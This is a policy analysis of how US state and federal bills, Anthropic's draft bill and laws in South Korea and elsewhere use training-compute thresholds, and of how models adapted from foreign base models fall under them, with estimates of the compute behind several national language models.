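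Illinois is stricter. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Penalties reach $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations (Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). New York's legislature also passed an audit requirement, but negotiators removed it after months of industry lobbying, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

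A big company in a country that adapts foreign models, such as a telecoms operator with an AI team, could easily have more than $500 million in revenue. That revenue alone brings no duties, because the company must first meet the compute test.

SB 53 does not mention distillation, but New York's RAISE Act did when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It covered a model made by distilling a frontier model if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* identifies that $5 million figure as the way smaller models could come under a state law. At the chip price and utilisation used earlier, $5 million buys about 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the ordinary threshold. A small team would still have been exempt, because the duties applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier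 models. The amendment that aligned New York's law with California's appears to have dropped the distillation clause, judging by how closely the three definitions now match.

California's definition does not mention the compute used to generate a frontier model's answers, so a developer who trains a student model on those answers counts only its own operations. The EU counts the compute used to generate the answers in some cases.

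California may change its definitions. By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, its Department of Technology must report to the legislature on updating them, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, whether outsiders can verify this, and the views of the open-source community (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*). In November the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one that California is still making.

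Other states could set different rules. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold. According to Reason Foundation, it applies to companies that spent at least $100 million over the previous year, including at least $5 million on one model.

### Restricting models by name

President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 creating voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. Developers can give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

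On 12 June the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, using export-control powers that let it restrict what American companies supply abroad. The models became available again on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's article calls the result a licensing system in practice.

No operation count triggered any of this. A company can calculate whether it has passed 10^26 operations, but not whether an official will decide that its model is too dangerous to share. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the action against one of the two models, Claude Fable 5, "terrible" and "ad hoc", and thinks it permanently damaged the reputation of American technology among allies. He still wants the government to be able to stop a dangerous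 model first and argue afterwards, but through a formal procedure that a company can quickly challenge in court.

This kind of control affects developers abroad who adapt existing models in a way that the thresholds do not. A developer in Nairobi who fine-tunes an American company's closed model through its programming interface loses both the base model and the fine-tuned version as soon as the company withdraws access. A developer who has already downloaded open weights keeps them.

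### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill before Congress began as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They introduced the frontier-model part on its own in July 2026, with four co-sponsors from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

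The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations and sorts developers above it into tiers by size.

| Developer | Additional test, over the past 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | None | A transparency report for each new or substantially modified model; reports of serious safety incidents |
| Large frontier | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A published risk framework, a yearly independent audit and registration |
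| Very large frontier | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department |

Each tier also carries the duties of those above it in the table. Fines can reach $1 million per violation per day.

The bill counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other substantial modification the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This is nearly California's wording, but the bill defines a frontier developer more loosely, as an entity that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power that meets the technical specifications". Most readers would take that to mean the entity's own compute, but the bill lacks California's explicit phrase about what the person has used. The Office of Rep. Lori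 Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shortens the definition to anyone who has trained "such a model". Under that wording, a university that fine-tuned a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations would have trained a frontier model and would have to produce a transparency report. The sponsors seem unlikely to want this, and copying a few words from the Californian law would remove the doubt.

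The bill also defines "substantial modification" oddly, as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Such a change could be adding a feature, offering a new way to fine-tune the model or releasing its weights. The definition gives little guidance on which operations to add up, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write more detailed criteria.

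One duty in the bill could affect those who adapt existing models. A developer that publishes the weights of a model it has so far kept private would have to publish a transparency report, including its risk assessments, before or at the time of release. After release, the original developer can do little about what others make of the model. The bill sets no further requirements for the fine-tuned versions that follow.

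The Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The bill directs the department to set the threshold so that it captures all the models that present catastrophic risk and no others. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations turned out to be dangerous, the department could not do this unless Congress amended the law.

The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days provisionally or 90 days after a full finding. The developer could challenge the order, and the Secretary would have to justify it. The summary describes this as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on such grounds, which would limit the scope for repeating June's export-control action. The power applies only to frontier developers, so a developer that adapts an existing model and stays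 below the threshold would not be subject to it, however dangerous its version, and would not have the protections against arbitrary use.

The bill would also override the catastrophic-risk provisions of the three state laws, while leaving states free to regulate how people use and deploy AI.

### Anthropic's draft and the 10^25 dispute

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. That threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's and the same as the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

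David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote on 17 October that some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of the post). On 30 November he argued that the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 used for leading models, so it would burden smaller companies with costs that the richest laboratories could easily absorb (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)). The 10^27 figure is an outside estimate, since the leading companies seldom publish their totals.

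A fixed compute threshold could cover more companies that pretrain models over time. Heim and Koessler put the chips for a 10^25 run at about $7 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. The number of models above any fixed threshold is also rising. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. They found that a relative threshold, covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would capture a much steadier number, about 14 to 16 a year. However, a few large companies train many of these models, so the number of companies covered would be smaller.

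"Most of Silicon Valley" is a much bigger claim, and whether it holds depends on whose operations count. Most startups that build on AI do not pretrain anything. A startup that fine-tunes Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on 10 billion tokens uses about 2.4 × 10^22 operations, about 1/400 of the 10^25 threshold. If it also had to count the 3.8 × 10^25 operations Meta used, those alone would put it over. With a threshold of 10^26, the startup would be under the limit whether or not Meta's operations counted. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 therefore makes the wording of the derivative clause much more important, because the lower threshold covers base models that small companies already use.

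Anthropic's published reply did not address this. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, answered what he saw as the four main criticisms of the draft. Mowshowitz's post groups his statement under preemption (federal law overriding state law), model blocking, risk thresholds and updates. The "risk thresholds" are the 50 casualties and $1 billion of damage. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it praised that law's exemptions for startups and smaller companies, which Anthropic thought less likely to develop powerful models. Under a 10^25 threshold that kept those exemptions, a small company would have to file a report on each model it released.

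Sacks had argued that mandatory testing would create long queues and handicap the US against China. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), written two months before the draft leaked, gives a more general reply. It notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though a sandwich shop there faces more rules than a leading AI company does at the federal level. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but restaurants don't have to evaluate bioweapons risk, and Sacks is worried about that kind of fixed cost.

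Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that when the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat the best American systems on several benchmarks in July, Sacks presented it as a reason to regulate lightly. Strong Chinese models also show a limit of American rules that depend on the original developer, because those rules do little about models adapted from Chinese ones.

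Safety advocates criticized the same draft as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, complained that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. The draft would also bar any other agency or official from suspending a model, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Cimino said the draft left the government's export controls and other national security powers alone. If so, foreign developers who adapt existing models would face both the 10^25 threshold and the risk of another sudden withdrawal.

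### What a foreign developer would face

A company in Hanoi might fine-tune two open-weight models on 10 billion tokens each. One is Llama 3.1 405B, and the other is a hypothetical Chinese model of the same size that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train. The company would spend about 2.4 × 10^22 operations fine-tuning each one and publish the results where Americans can download them.

| Rule | Adapted Llama 3.1 405B | Adapted Chinese model |
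|---|---|---|
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | No duties | No duties |
| FRONTIER Act, counting the company's own operations | No duties | No duties |
| FRONTIER Act, counting the base model's operations too | No duties | Transparency report and incident reports |
| A 10^25 line, counting the company's own operations | No duties | No duties |
| A 10^25 line, counting the base model's operations too | Covered | Covered |
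| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No duties for anyone | Original developer answers for the derivative |

The company would not be exempt just because it is foreign. The FRONTIER Act applies to entities "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", and its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer does not mention location. In practice, an American regulator would struggle to fine a small company with no office or assets in the US, and would also struggle to fine the Chinese developer of the base model.

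The choice of base model affects the company more through what the original developer has to do. If an American developer trained the model with more than 10^26 operations, the company can read a transparency report that covers the model's intended uses, restrictions and, for the largest developers, a summary of the risk assessments. Llama 3.1 405B is below that figure, so no state law requires a report for it. The Chinese model is above it, but whether its developer publishes a similar report depends mostly on Chinese rules and the developer's own habits. Nobody has to examine either model after the fine-tuning in Hanoi unless Vietnamese law requires it.

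## Which countries adapt foreign models, and what rules have they written?

Developers in Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia, Bulgaria and Poland have made national or regional language models by continuing the training of American, French and Chinese ones. Where they have published enough to calculate the added compute, it is below 10^23 FLOP, the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model. Switzerland, South Korea and India have pretrained their own models, and those described here all used less than 10^25 FLOP. South Korea's AI law sets a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, about 13 times the compute of the largest of these national models.

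### Adding a language to someone else's model

Most of these projects started because the best open-weight models handle English much better than the local language. *BgGPT 1.0* (Alexandrov, Raychev and colleagues, 2024), which describes Bulgaria's model, reports that even strong models got worse at mathematics and factual questions when users wrote in Bulgarian, and sometimes replied in English. INSAIT, the institute at Sofia University that makes BgGPT, continued pretraining Google's Gemma 2 on more than 100 billion tokens of Bulgarian and English text, using 64 H100 chips. The larger version's average on ten Bulgarian tests rose from 60.5 to 64.7, while its English average stayed at 75.1. INSAIT offers BgGPT through a public chat service and expects schools to be important users.

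Singapore's SEA-LION covers the languages of Southeast Asia. AI Singapore, a national research programme, built the latest version from Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3. According to its technical report, *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), the team continued pretraining the larger model on 33.5 billion tokens, using 32 of Nvidia's H200 chips for 187 hours. That is about 6,000 chip-hours, or roughly $11,000 at the H100 price used earlier. After this and a further round of post-training, the model's score on a set of Southeast Asian tests rose from 49.3 to 63.4. The team concluded that regional adaptation can bring large gains without building a new model from scratch.

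GoTo, a ride-hailing and payments company, began Indonesia's Sahabat-AI project with the telecoms operator Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. According to *Gemma2 9B CPT Sahabat-AI v1 base*, the model's page on a public repository, the developers started from an earlier SEA-LION model, which AI Singapore had made from Gemma 2, and trained it on about 50 billion more tokens. GoTo's page on the wider family of models lists intended uses such as virtual assistants that can handle Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese.

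Poland's Bielik is a much more extensive adaptation. Its developers took Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral, and enlarged it from 32 layers to 50 by copying some of its layers. *Bielik 11B v3* (Ociepa, Flis and colleagues, 2026) reports that they then trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens in 32 languages, with more than half of the documents in Polish. They say they built on an existing model to use resources efficiently, and they chose a size that runs on a consumer graphics card.

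Thailand's Typhoon 2 is adapted from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. *Typhoon 2* (2024) reports that the developers used a single machine with eight H100 chips, and trained on only a sample of their data because they lacked the resources to use all of it. At 50% utilisation, that machine would take almost ten months to perform 10^23 operations. The table below leaves out Typhoon 2 because the available figures don't include a token count or running time.

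The table estimates added compute with the 6PD formula, counting only the tokens the adapters trained on.

| Adapted model | Base model and origin | Tokens added | Added FLOP | Times below 10^23 / 10^25 / 10^26 | Share of base model's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v4.8, 120B (Singapore) | Nemotron 3 Super, Nvidia, US | 33.5 billion | 2.4 × 10^21 | 41 / 4,100 / 41,000 | Far below a third |
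| SEA-LION v4.8, 30B (Singapore) | Nemotron 3 Nano, Nvidia, US | 150 billion | 2.7 × 10^21 | 37 / 3,700 / 37,000 | Far below a third |
| Sahabat-AI, 9B (Indonesia) | SEA-LION v3, Singapore, from Google's Gemma 2 | 50 billion | 2.7 × 10^21 | 37 / 3,700 / 37,000 | 0.6% |
| BgGPT, 27B (Bulgaria) | Gemma 2, Google, US | 100 billion | 1.6 × 10^22 | 6 / 620 / 6,200 | 0.8% |
| Bielik v3, 11B (Poland) | Mistral 7B, Mistral, France | 1.1 trillion | 7.3 × 10^22 | 1.4 / 140 / 1,400 | Unknown |

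The shares for Indonesia and Bulgaria use token counts from Google's *Gemma 2* (2024), which reports 8 trillion for the 9-billion-parameter model and 13 trillion for the 27-billion one. Singapore's larger model would reach a third only if Nvidia had pretrained the base on about 100 billion tokens or fewer, but developers of models that size use trillions.

Sahabat-AI is also an example of a model modified by successive developers, a case the EU guidelines leave unresolved. *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on building a Southeast Asian model cheaply, reports that AI Singapore trained Gemma 2 on another 200 billion tokens to make SEA-LION version 3.5. If version 3 took the same, the SEA-LION and Sahabat-AI adaptations together added about 3% to Google's original training. At that size, it makes no practical difference whether Google's or Singapore's model counts as the "original model".

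### Where the counting goes wrong

Bielik's developers may be unable to tell whether the EU's one-third rule applies to them, because Mistral has not published how many tokens it used to train the original model. The Polish team enlarged that model, so the comparison has to be made in FLOP rather than tokens. Bielik's 7.3 × 10^22 FLOP is a third of the original compute if Mistral trained on about 5.2 trillion tokens. Mistral's figure could plausibly be higher or lower, since Meta used 2 trillion tokens for its Llama 2 models in 2023 and Google used 8 trillion for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 a year later. If the developers could not estimate the original compute, the Commission's substitute threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP would apply, and Bielik exceeds that by a factor of two.

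If the team does count as a provider, it would need only a copyright policy and a data summary, because its release is free and open-source. Ociepa and colleagues already exclude sources whose owners have reserved their rights, and they publish a breakdown of their corpus by language.

The amount of compute also does not show whether a developer adapted a model or built one. The company DatologyAI trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, and *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, puts the compute at 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. That is a third less than the Polish team used to adapt Mistral's model.

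A regulator's compute estimate also depends on which records it has. For SEA-LION's larger model, the token formula gives 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, but 32 chips running for 187 hours at 50% of peak speed would have performed about 1.1 × 10^22. The two figures agree only if the chips ran at about 11% of peak. An inspector who worked from the cloud rental records and assumed 50% would therefore get a figure more than four times too high, well outside the 30% margin the Commission allows. Neither figure is near a threshold, though the higher one would be a third of the substitute threshold that Bielik exceeded.

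The same text also takes more compute to process in some languages than in others. A model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, works best on the languages its makers had in mind. *SEA-LION-v4.8* reports that Nvidia's tokenizer turns Khmer, Lao and Tamil text into about five times as many tokens as AI Singapore's earlier one did. A developer that adapts Nvidia's model to Khmer therefore uses about five times as much compute per sentence, all of which counts toward any threshold, but the model learns no more. The team found that it learns less, if anything, because the fragments represent the language poorly. The effect is smaller in Polish. The preamble to Poland's constitution takes 747 tokens in Mistral's tokenizer and 375 in one designed for Polish.

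For smaller languages, the supply of text limits fine-tuning well before the one-third rule does. INSAIT's *Announcing BgGPT 3.0* describes how the team adapted Google's Gemma 3 to Bulgarian. It started with 113 million web documents and kept about 23 million, or less than 40 billion tokens, after removing near-copies and poor text. The team had aimed for 100 billion tokens in earlier versions, but gains on its tests had levelled off, so this time it repeated the better documents. If Gemma 3 took as much text to pretrain as Gemma 2, INSAIT would need more than 100 passes over its text to reach a third of that amount. Google also provided cloud credits for the training, so the base model and the compute came from the same American company.

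### Countries that pretrain their own

Switzerland has come closest to the EU's upper threshold. Two technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre trained the 70-billion-parameter Apertus from scratch on 15 trillion tokens. *Apertus* (2025) reports that training used 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and took around 6 million chip-hours.

The same group released an upgrade in October 2026 that adds images and audio. According to *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the team continued pretraining the large model on 2 trillion more tokens and an 8-billion-parameter version on 4 trillion. The larger model's additional training took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, all of which counts towards the same model because its own developers did the work. This brings the total to about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Three more upgrades of the same size would take Apertus past 10^25, and it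 would then be presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU, where anyone can download it.

An outside team could have taught the smaller Apertus model to handle pictures and speech without becoming a provider, because the work took four trillion tokens, or 27% of the 15 trillion used to train the original, which is below the one-third threshold. No rule required the Swiss team to test for dangerous abilities, but Xu and colleagues report manual pre-release tests on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, hacking and disinformation.

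The Indian startup Sarvam AI moved from adapting a foreign model to pretraining its own within a short time. It built Sarvam-M from Mistral Small. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes two successors that the company trained from scratch in India, using compute from the government's IndiaAI Mission. On a general index of model ability, Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gives 18 points to Sarvam 105B, 12 to Sarvam 30B and 8 to Sarvam-M. Sarvam 105B has more than four times as many parameters as Sarvam-M, so pretraining in India can't be credited with all of the improvement.

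South Korea has the most ambitious programme. Its Ministry of Science and ICT pays for chips for several teams, which compete to produce a national model that reaches 95% of the performance of the world's best. SK Telecom, one of the competitors, planned its training around a compute budget of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, based on 1,024 H200 chips running for about 75 days at an expected 384 trillion operations per second each (*A.X K1 Technical Report*, 2026). Another competitor, the startup Upstage, trained its latest model on about 12 trillion tokens (*Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, 2026).

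| Model pretrained at home | Tokens | Training FLOP | Compared with 10^25 | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B, first version (Switzerland) | 15 trillion | 6.7 × 10^24 | 1.5 times below | 15 times below |
| A.X K1 (South Korea) | About 10 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 (budget) | 4 times below | 39 times below |
| Solar Open 2 (South Korea) | About 12 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 | 9 times below | 93 times below |
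| Sarvam 105B (India) | 12 trillion | 7 × 10^23 | 14 times below | 140 times below |
| Sarvam 30B (India) | 16 trillion | 2.3 × 10^23 | 43 times below | 430 times below |

The figures for Solar Open 2 and the Sarvam models come from the 6PD formula with active parameters, and leave out post-training.

All five models are general-purpose under the EU's 10^23 figure. None would be a frontier model in California, or anywhere else that uses 10^26.

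### What counts as "from scratch" in South Korea

Only domestic models could win in the Korean programme. The ministry's guidance defined a domestic model as one whose developer does everything from design to pretraining, and it excluded models made by fine-tuning a foreign one. By that definition, none of the adapted models in the first table is domestic.

The first disputes broke out around the New Year. The head of a rival startup alleged on the code-sharing site GitHub that Upstage's earlier model, Solar Open 100B, was derived from a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Digital Today). Upstage held a public session on 2 January, where its chief executive showed training logs and intermediate versions of the model (KoreaTechDesk). The accuser apologised.

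Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company, had added a vision encoder, the component that turns images into numbers, to its model using weights from Alibaba's Qwen. On 15 January the ministry dropped Naver Cloud from the competition, although its model had passed the benchmark tests. The ministry accepted that developers everywhere use open-source parts, but insisted that a team must reset the weights to their starting values and train them itself. Naver replied that it had its own encoder and had made little use of Alibaba's, but the explanation arrived after the evaluation had begun and the ministry did not consider it (Asia Business Daily).

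Korean academics disagreed about whether this was the right test. In Digital Today's *'From scratch' debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*, Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University defends the decision, arguing that models meant for core national infrastructure must not depend on foreign technology. In the same article, Kyung-jeon Lee of Kyung Hee University argues that the legal right to modify and run a model matters more than who trained it. By that standard, a downloaded model with a permissive licence would qualify, as would most of the adaptations described above. The American withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June gave some support to both positions. According to Asia Business Daily's *'Sovereign AI' Gains Momentum Amid U.S. Export Controls*, it strengthened the argument for building models at home, but it did not affect open weights that people had already downloaded.

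The rule seems to let a team reuse weights as long as they are its own. Upstage copied 5.7 billion of the 250 billion parameters in its newest model, Solar Open 2, from its own previous model and set the rest at random. The ministry kept the company in the competition in August. In a trial on a slightly smaller model, the copied weights let training reach a given error after 12.6 billion tokens instead of 21.5 billion. The trial covered only the beginning of training, so the saving may be slight over the full 12 trillion tokens.

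Korea's test therefore measures where a model's components came from, while the EU's one-third rule measures how much training a team did itself. Naver failed the Korean test because of the origin of one component. Under the EU rule, a team that started entirely from Alibaba's model would count as having made a new model only if its own training was large enough. The rules also differ in purpose, since Korea uses its test to award subsidies, not to impose duties.

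Korean models have not yet reached the performance the government wants. Money Today's *Second round of the extended match... Concerns over falling behind global models* (2026) reports that the best-scoring Korean entrant, Motif, had 47 points on a widely used index in August, against 63 for the leading American model. By the government's calculation, the 95% target required more than 57. The ministry eliminated Motif because users found it less useful than the other entrants. The three remaining teams each get 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips, and officials are considering whether to put the whole budget behind a single model.

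### South Korea's threshold of 10^26

South Korea's AI Basic Act passed in December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026. It has separate requirements for generative AI, "high-impact" AI in sensitive uses, and "high-performance" AI. Its implementing decree sets the threshold for high-performance AI at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute. An operator of such a system may have to manage its risks throughout its life, protect users and report to the Ministry of Science and ICT, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The ministry's draft safety notice combined the compute threshold with risk-based criteria, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*.

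The ministry said it based the number on rules abroad, particularly the American 10^26 figure, and on the progress of the technology. When it published the draft decree in September 2025, it said that no model in the world met the standard but that it expected some to (Asia Business Daily). If the outside estimate of about 10^27 FLOP for leading models is right, some now do, all of them foreign. The Act applies to foreign companies when their conduct affects the Korean market, so in practice the safety duties fall on American and perhaps Chinese developers.

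Korean developers are far from reaching 10^26 FLOP. At the speed SK Telecom planned for, its 1,024 chips would take eight years to get there. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported on the day the law took effect that officials described it as the first national law to require safety measures for frontier AI. So far, the government has not imposed those measures on any of the models it is paying for.

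A Korean company that adapts a foreign model might be covered even if it adds little compute. The decree applies its threshold to an AI system's cumulative compute and, unlike California's law, does not clearly limit the count to compute the operator itself used. Read literally, it would cover a company in Seoul that fine-tunes an open-weight model pretrained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, even if the company added only 10^22. That would be an odd result, since SK Telecom would not be covered. The decree could also be read as making only the original developer responsible. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that the Act gives little detail about which companies in the supply chain each duty binds, and leaves that to the decree and the ministry's guidelines.

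Most Korean companies that adapt foreign models are more likely to fall under the rules on high-impact AI than under rules based on compute. Whether the high-impact rules apply depends on the area in which a company uses the system and on how severely and how often it could affect people's rights. The rules require human oversight, a plan for protecting users and records of the company's safety measures.

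Critics have called the law both too strict and too weak. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, lists the compute threshold among the Act's "blunt obligations" and favours oversight based on how systems perform. Kyoungsic Min, a privacy counsel in South Korea, criticised the draft decree in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*. The compute threshold supports Min's view, since a threshold 39 times higher than SK Telecom's compute budget can hardly burden Korean industry. ITIF's complaint fits better with the Act's labelling duties, which apply to ordinary products.

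The legislature has since amended the Act. The changes due to take effect on 21 July 2026 included a broader definition of groups who have trouble accessing AI, such as job seekers and farmers, and a preference for AI products in public purchasing (Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026)).

### Countries without a compute threshold

Japan decided against a law that restricts developers. Its AI Promotion Act of May 2025 mostly gives tasks to the government, such as drawing up a national plan. Companies are supposed to cooperate with official measures, and the government can investigate harmful uses and issue guidance, but the Act contains no fines. The government reasoned that existing laws already deal with many of the harms, and that Japan was behind other countries in using AI and should not discourage it. The Act treats Japanese companies that pretrain models the same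 as the many more that adapt them.

India reached a similar conclusion in the AI governance guidelines that its IT ministry published in November 2025. The drafting committee thought a separate AI law unnecessary for now because existing laws on information technology, data protection and crime cover most of the risks. The guidelines are voluntary, so Sarvam AI's safety training, which includes a dataset of risks specific to India, is the company's own choice. Since February 2026, however, binding rules have required online platforms to label synthetic images, audio and video.

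Vietnam passed an AI law in December 2025 that took effect in March 2026. It sorts AI systems into three risk levels according to the harm they might do. For the Hanoi company that fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B, the risk level therefore doesn't depend on the 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP it used for fine-tuning or the 3.8 × 10^25 Meta used to train the original model. If a hospital uses the fine-tuned model for diagnosis, the system may well be high-risk and need an assessment, while the same model in a tool for writing advertisements would probably face only light duties.

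Kazakhstan's AI law, which President Tokayev signed in November 2025, also grades systems by risk. It bans certain uses, such as covert manipulation, and requires labels on synthetic content. The country is a typical adapter, since a university institute built its best-known language model, KazLLM, from Meta's Llama.

Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that would regulate high-risk uses of AI and add duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The bill borrows that term from the EU but leaves out the FLOP threshold, so a regulator would have to decide which models qualify. The Chamber of Deputies had not voted on it by the end of 2025.

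China pretrains models on a large scale but has no compute threshold. Since August 2023 it has regulated generative AI that companies offer to the public. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The rules cover a company that fine-tunes another developer's model for a public chatbot, but not a laboratory that trains a much larger model for its own research.

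| Country | What triggers duties | Does a local model meet the trigger? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 10^26 FLOP plus risk criteria; also high-impact uses and generative AI | No Korean model described here meets the compute test; adapted models can meet the others | In force since January 2026 |
| Japan | No threshold; a general duty to cooperate with the government | Does not depend on the model | In force since 2025 |
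| India | Existing laws; labelling of synthetic media | Depends on use | Voluntary guidelines since November 2025 |
| Vietnam | Level of risk | Depends on use | In force since March 2026 |
| Kazakhstan | Level of risk; banned uses | Depends on use | In force since January 2026 |
| Brazil | High-risk use; systemic risk without a FLOP figure | Depends on use and on a regulator's decision | Bill; passed by the Senate only, as of the end of 2025 |
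| China | Offering generative AI to the public | Yes, many, including adapted ones | In force since August 2023 |

Singapore and Switzerland have no general AI law. Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks for companies that build and use AI. Switzerland's government decided in February 2025 to ratify the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and amend existing laws where necessary. A draft is due by the end of 2026. For now, the most detailed AI rules that apply to Apertus are the EU's, and its developers published documentation using the EU's template when they released the first version.

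## Can a model below the threshold match one above it?

Yes, especially if the model above the threshold is a year or two older. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. American state laws use 10^26 operations as the threshold for a frontier model.

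### What Anthropic disclosed

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, mainly responds to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and discusses compute as a side point. Pachocki had suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a raw model predicts text, and hold back at each limit until they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan thinks loss alone would make a poor limit. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that he thinks algorithms have improved so fast that total training compute is now a much poorer guide to ability than loss. He also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations on any single training run, even if it put no limits on its own research.

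McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that outsiders usually overestimate the compute behind Claude models, and that many of the 2026 models used far less than 10^26 operations. He later clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (backslashN, 2026).

Neither man gave a total for any model or named the ones below 10^26. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same thread, points out that "most" would still be true if the largest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more. The statement also covers only released models, and Anthropic's strongest internal model scores higher than its best released one, Claude Fable 5.2 (186 against 179 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks). It is unclear how Anthropic treated the compute used to write synthetic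 training text, or the compute behind any larger Claude model that served as a teacher.

A Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model under California law, so Anthropic does not have to publish a transparency report when it releases one. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers.

The disclosure is hard to reconcile with public estimates. Days earlier, EconoTimes reported David Sacks's figure for leading models as roughly 10^27, more than ten times the compute of most 2026 Claude models. Sacks may still be right about other companies. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, used 4.6 × 10^26. But if leading models can use just under 10^26, the 10^25 threshold that Sacks opposes is about a tenth of the compute used at the frontier, rather than the hundredth he had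 claimed.

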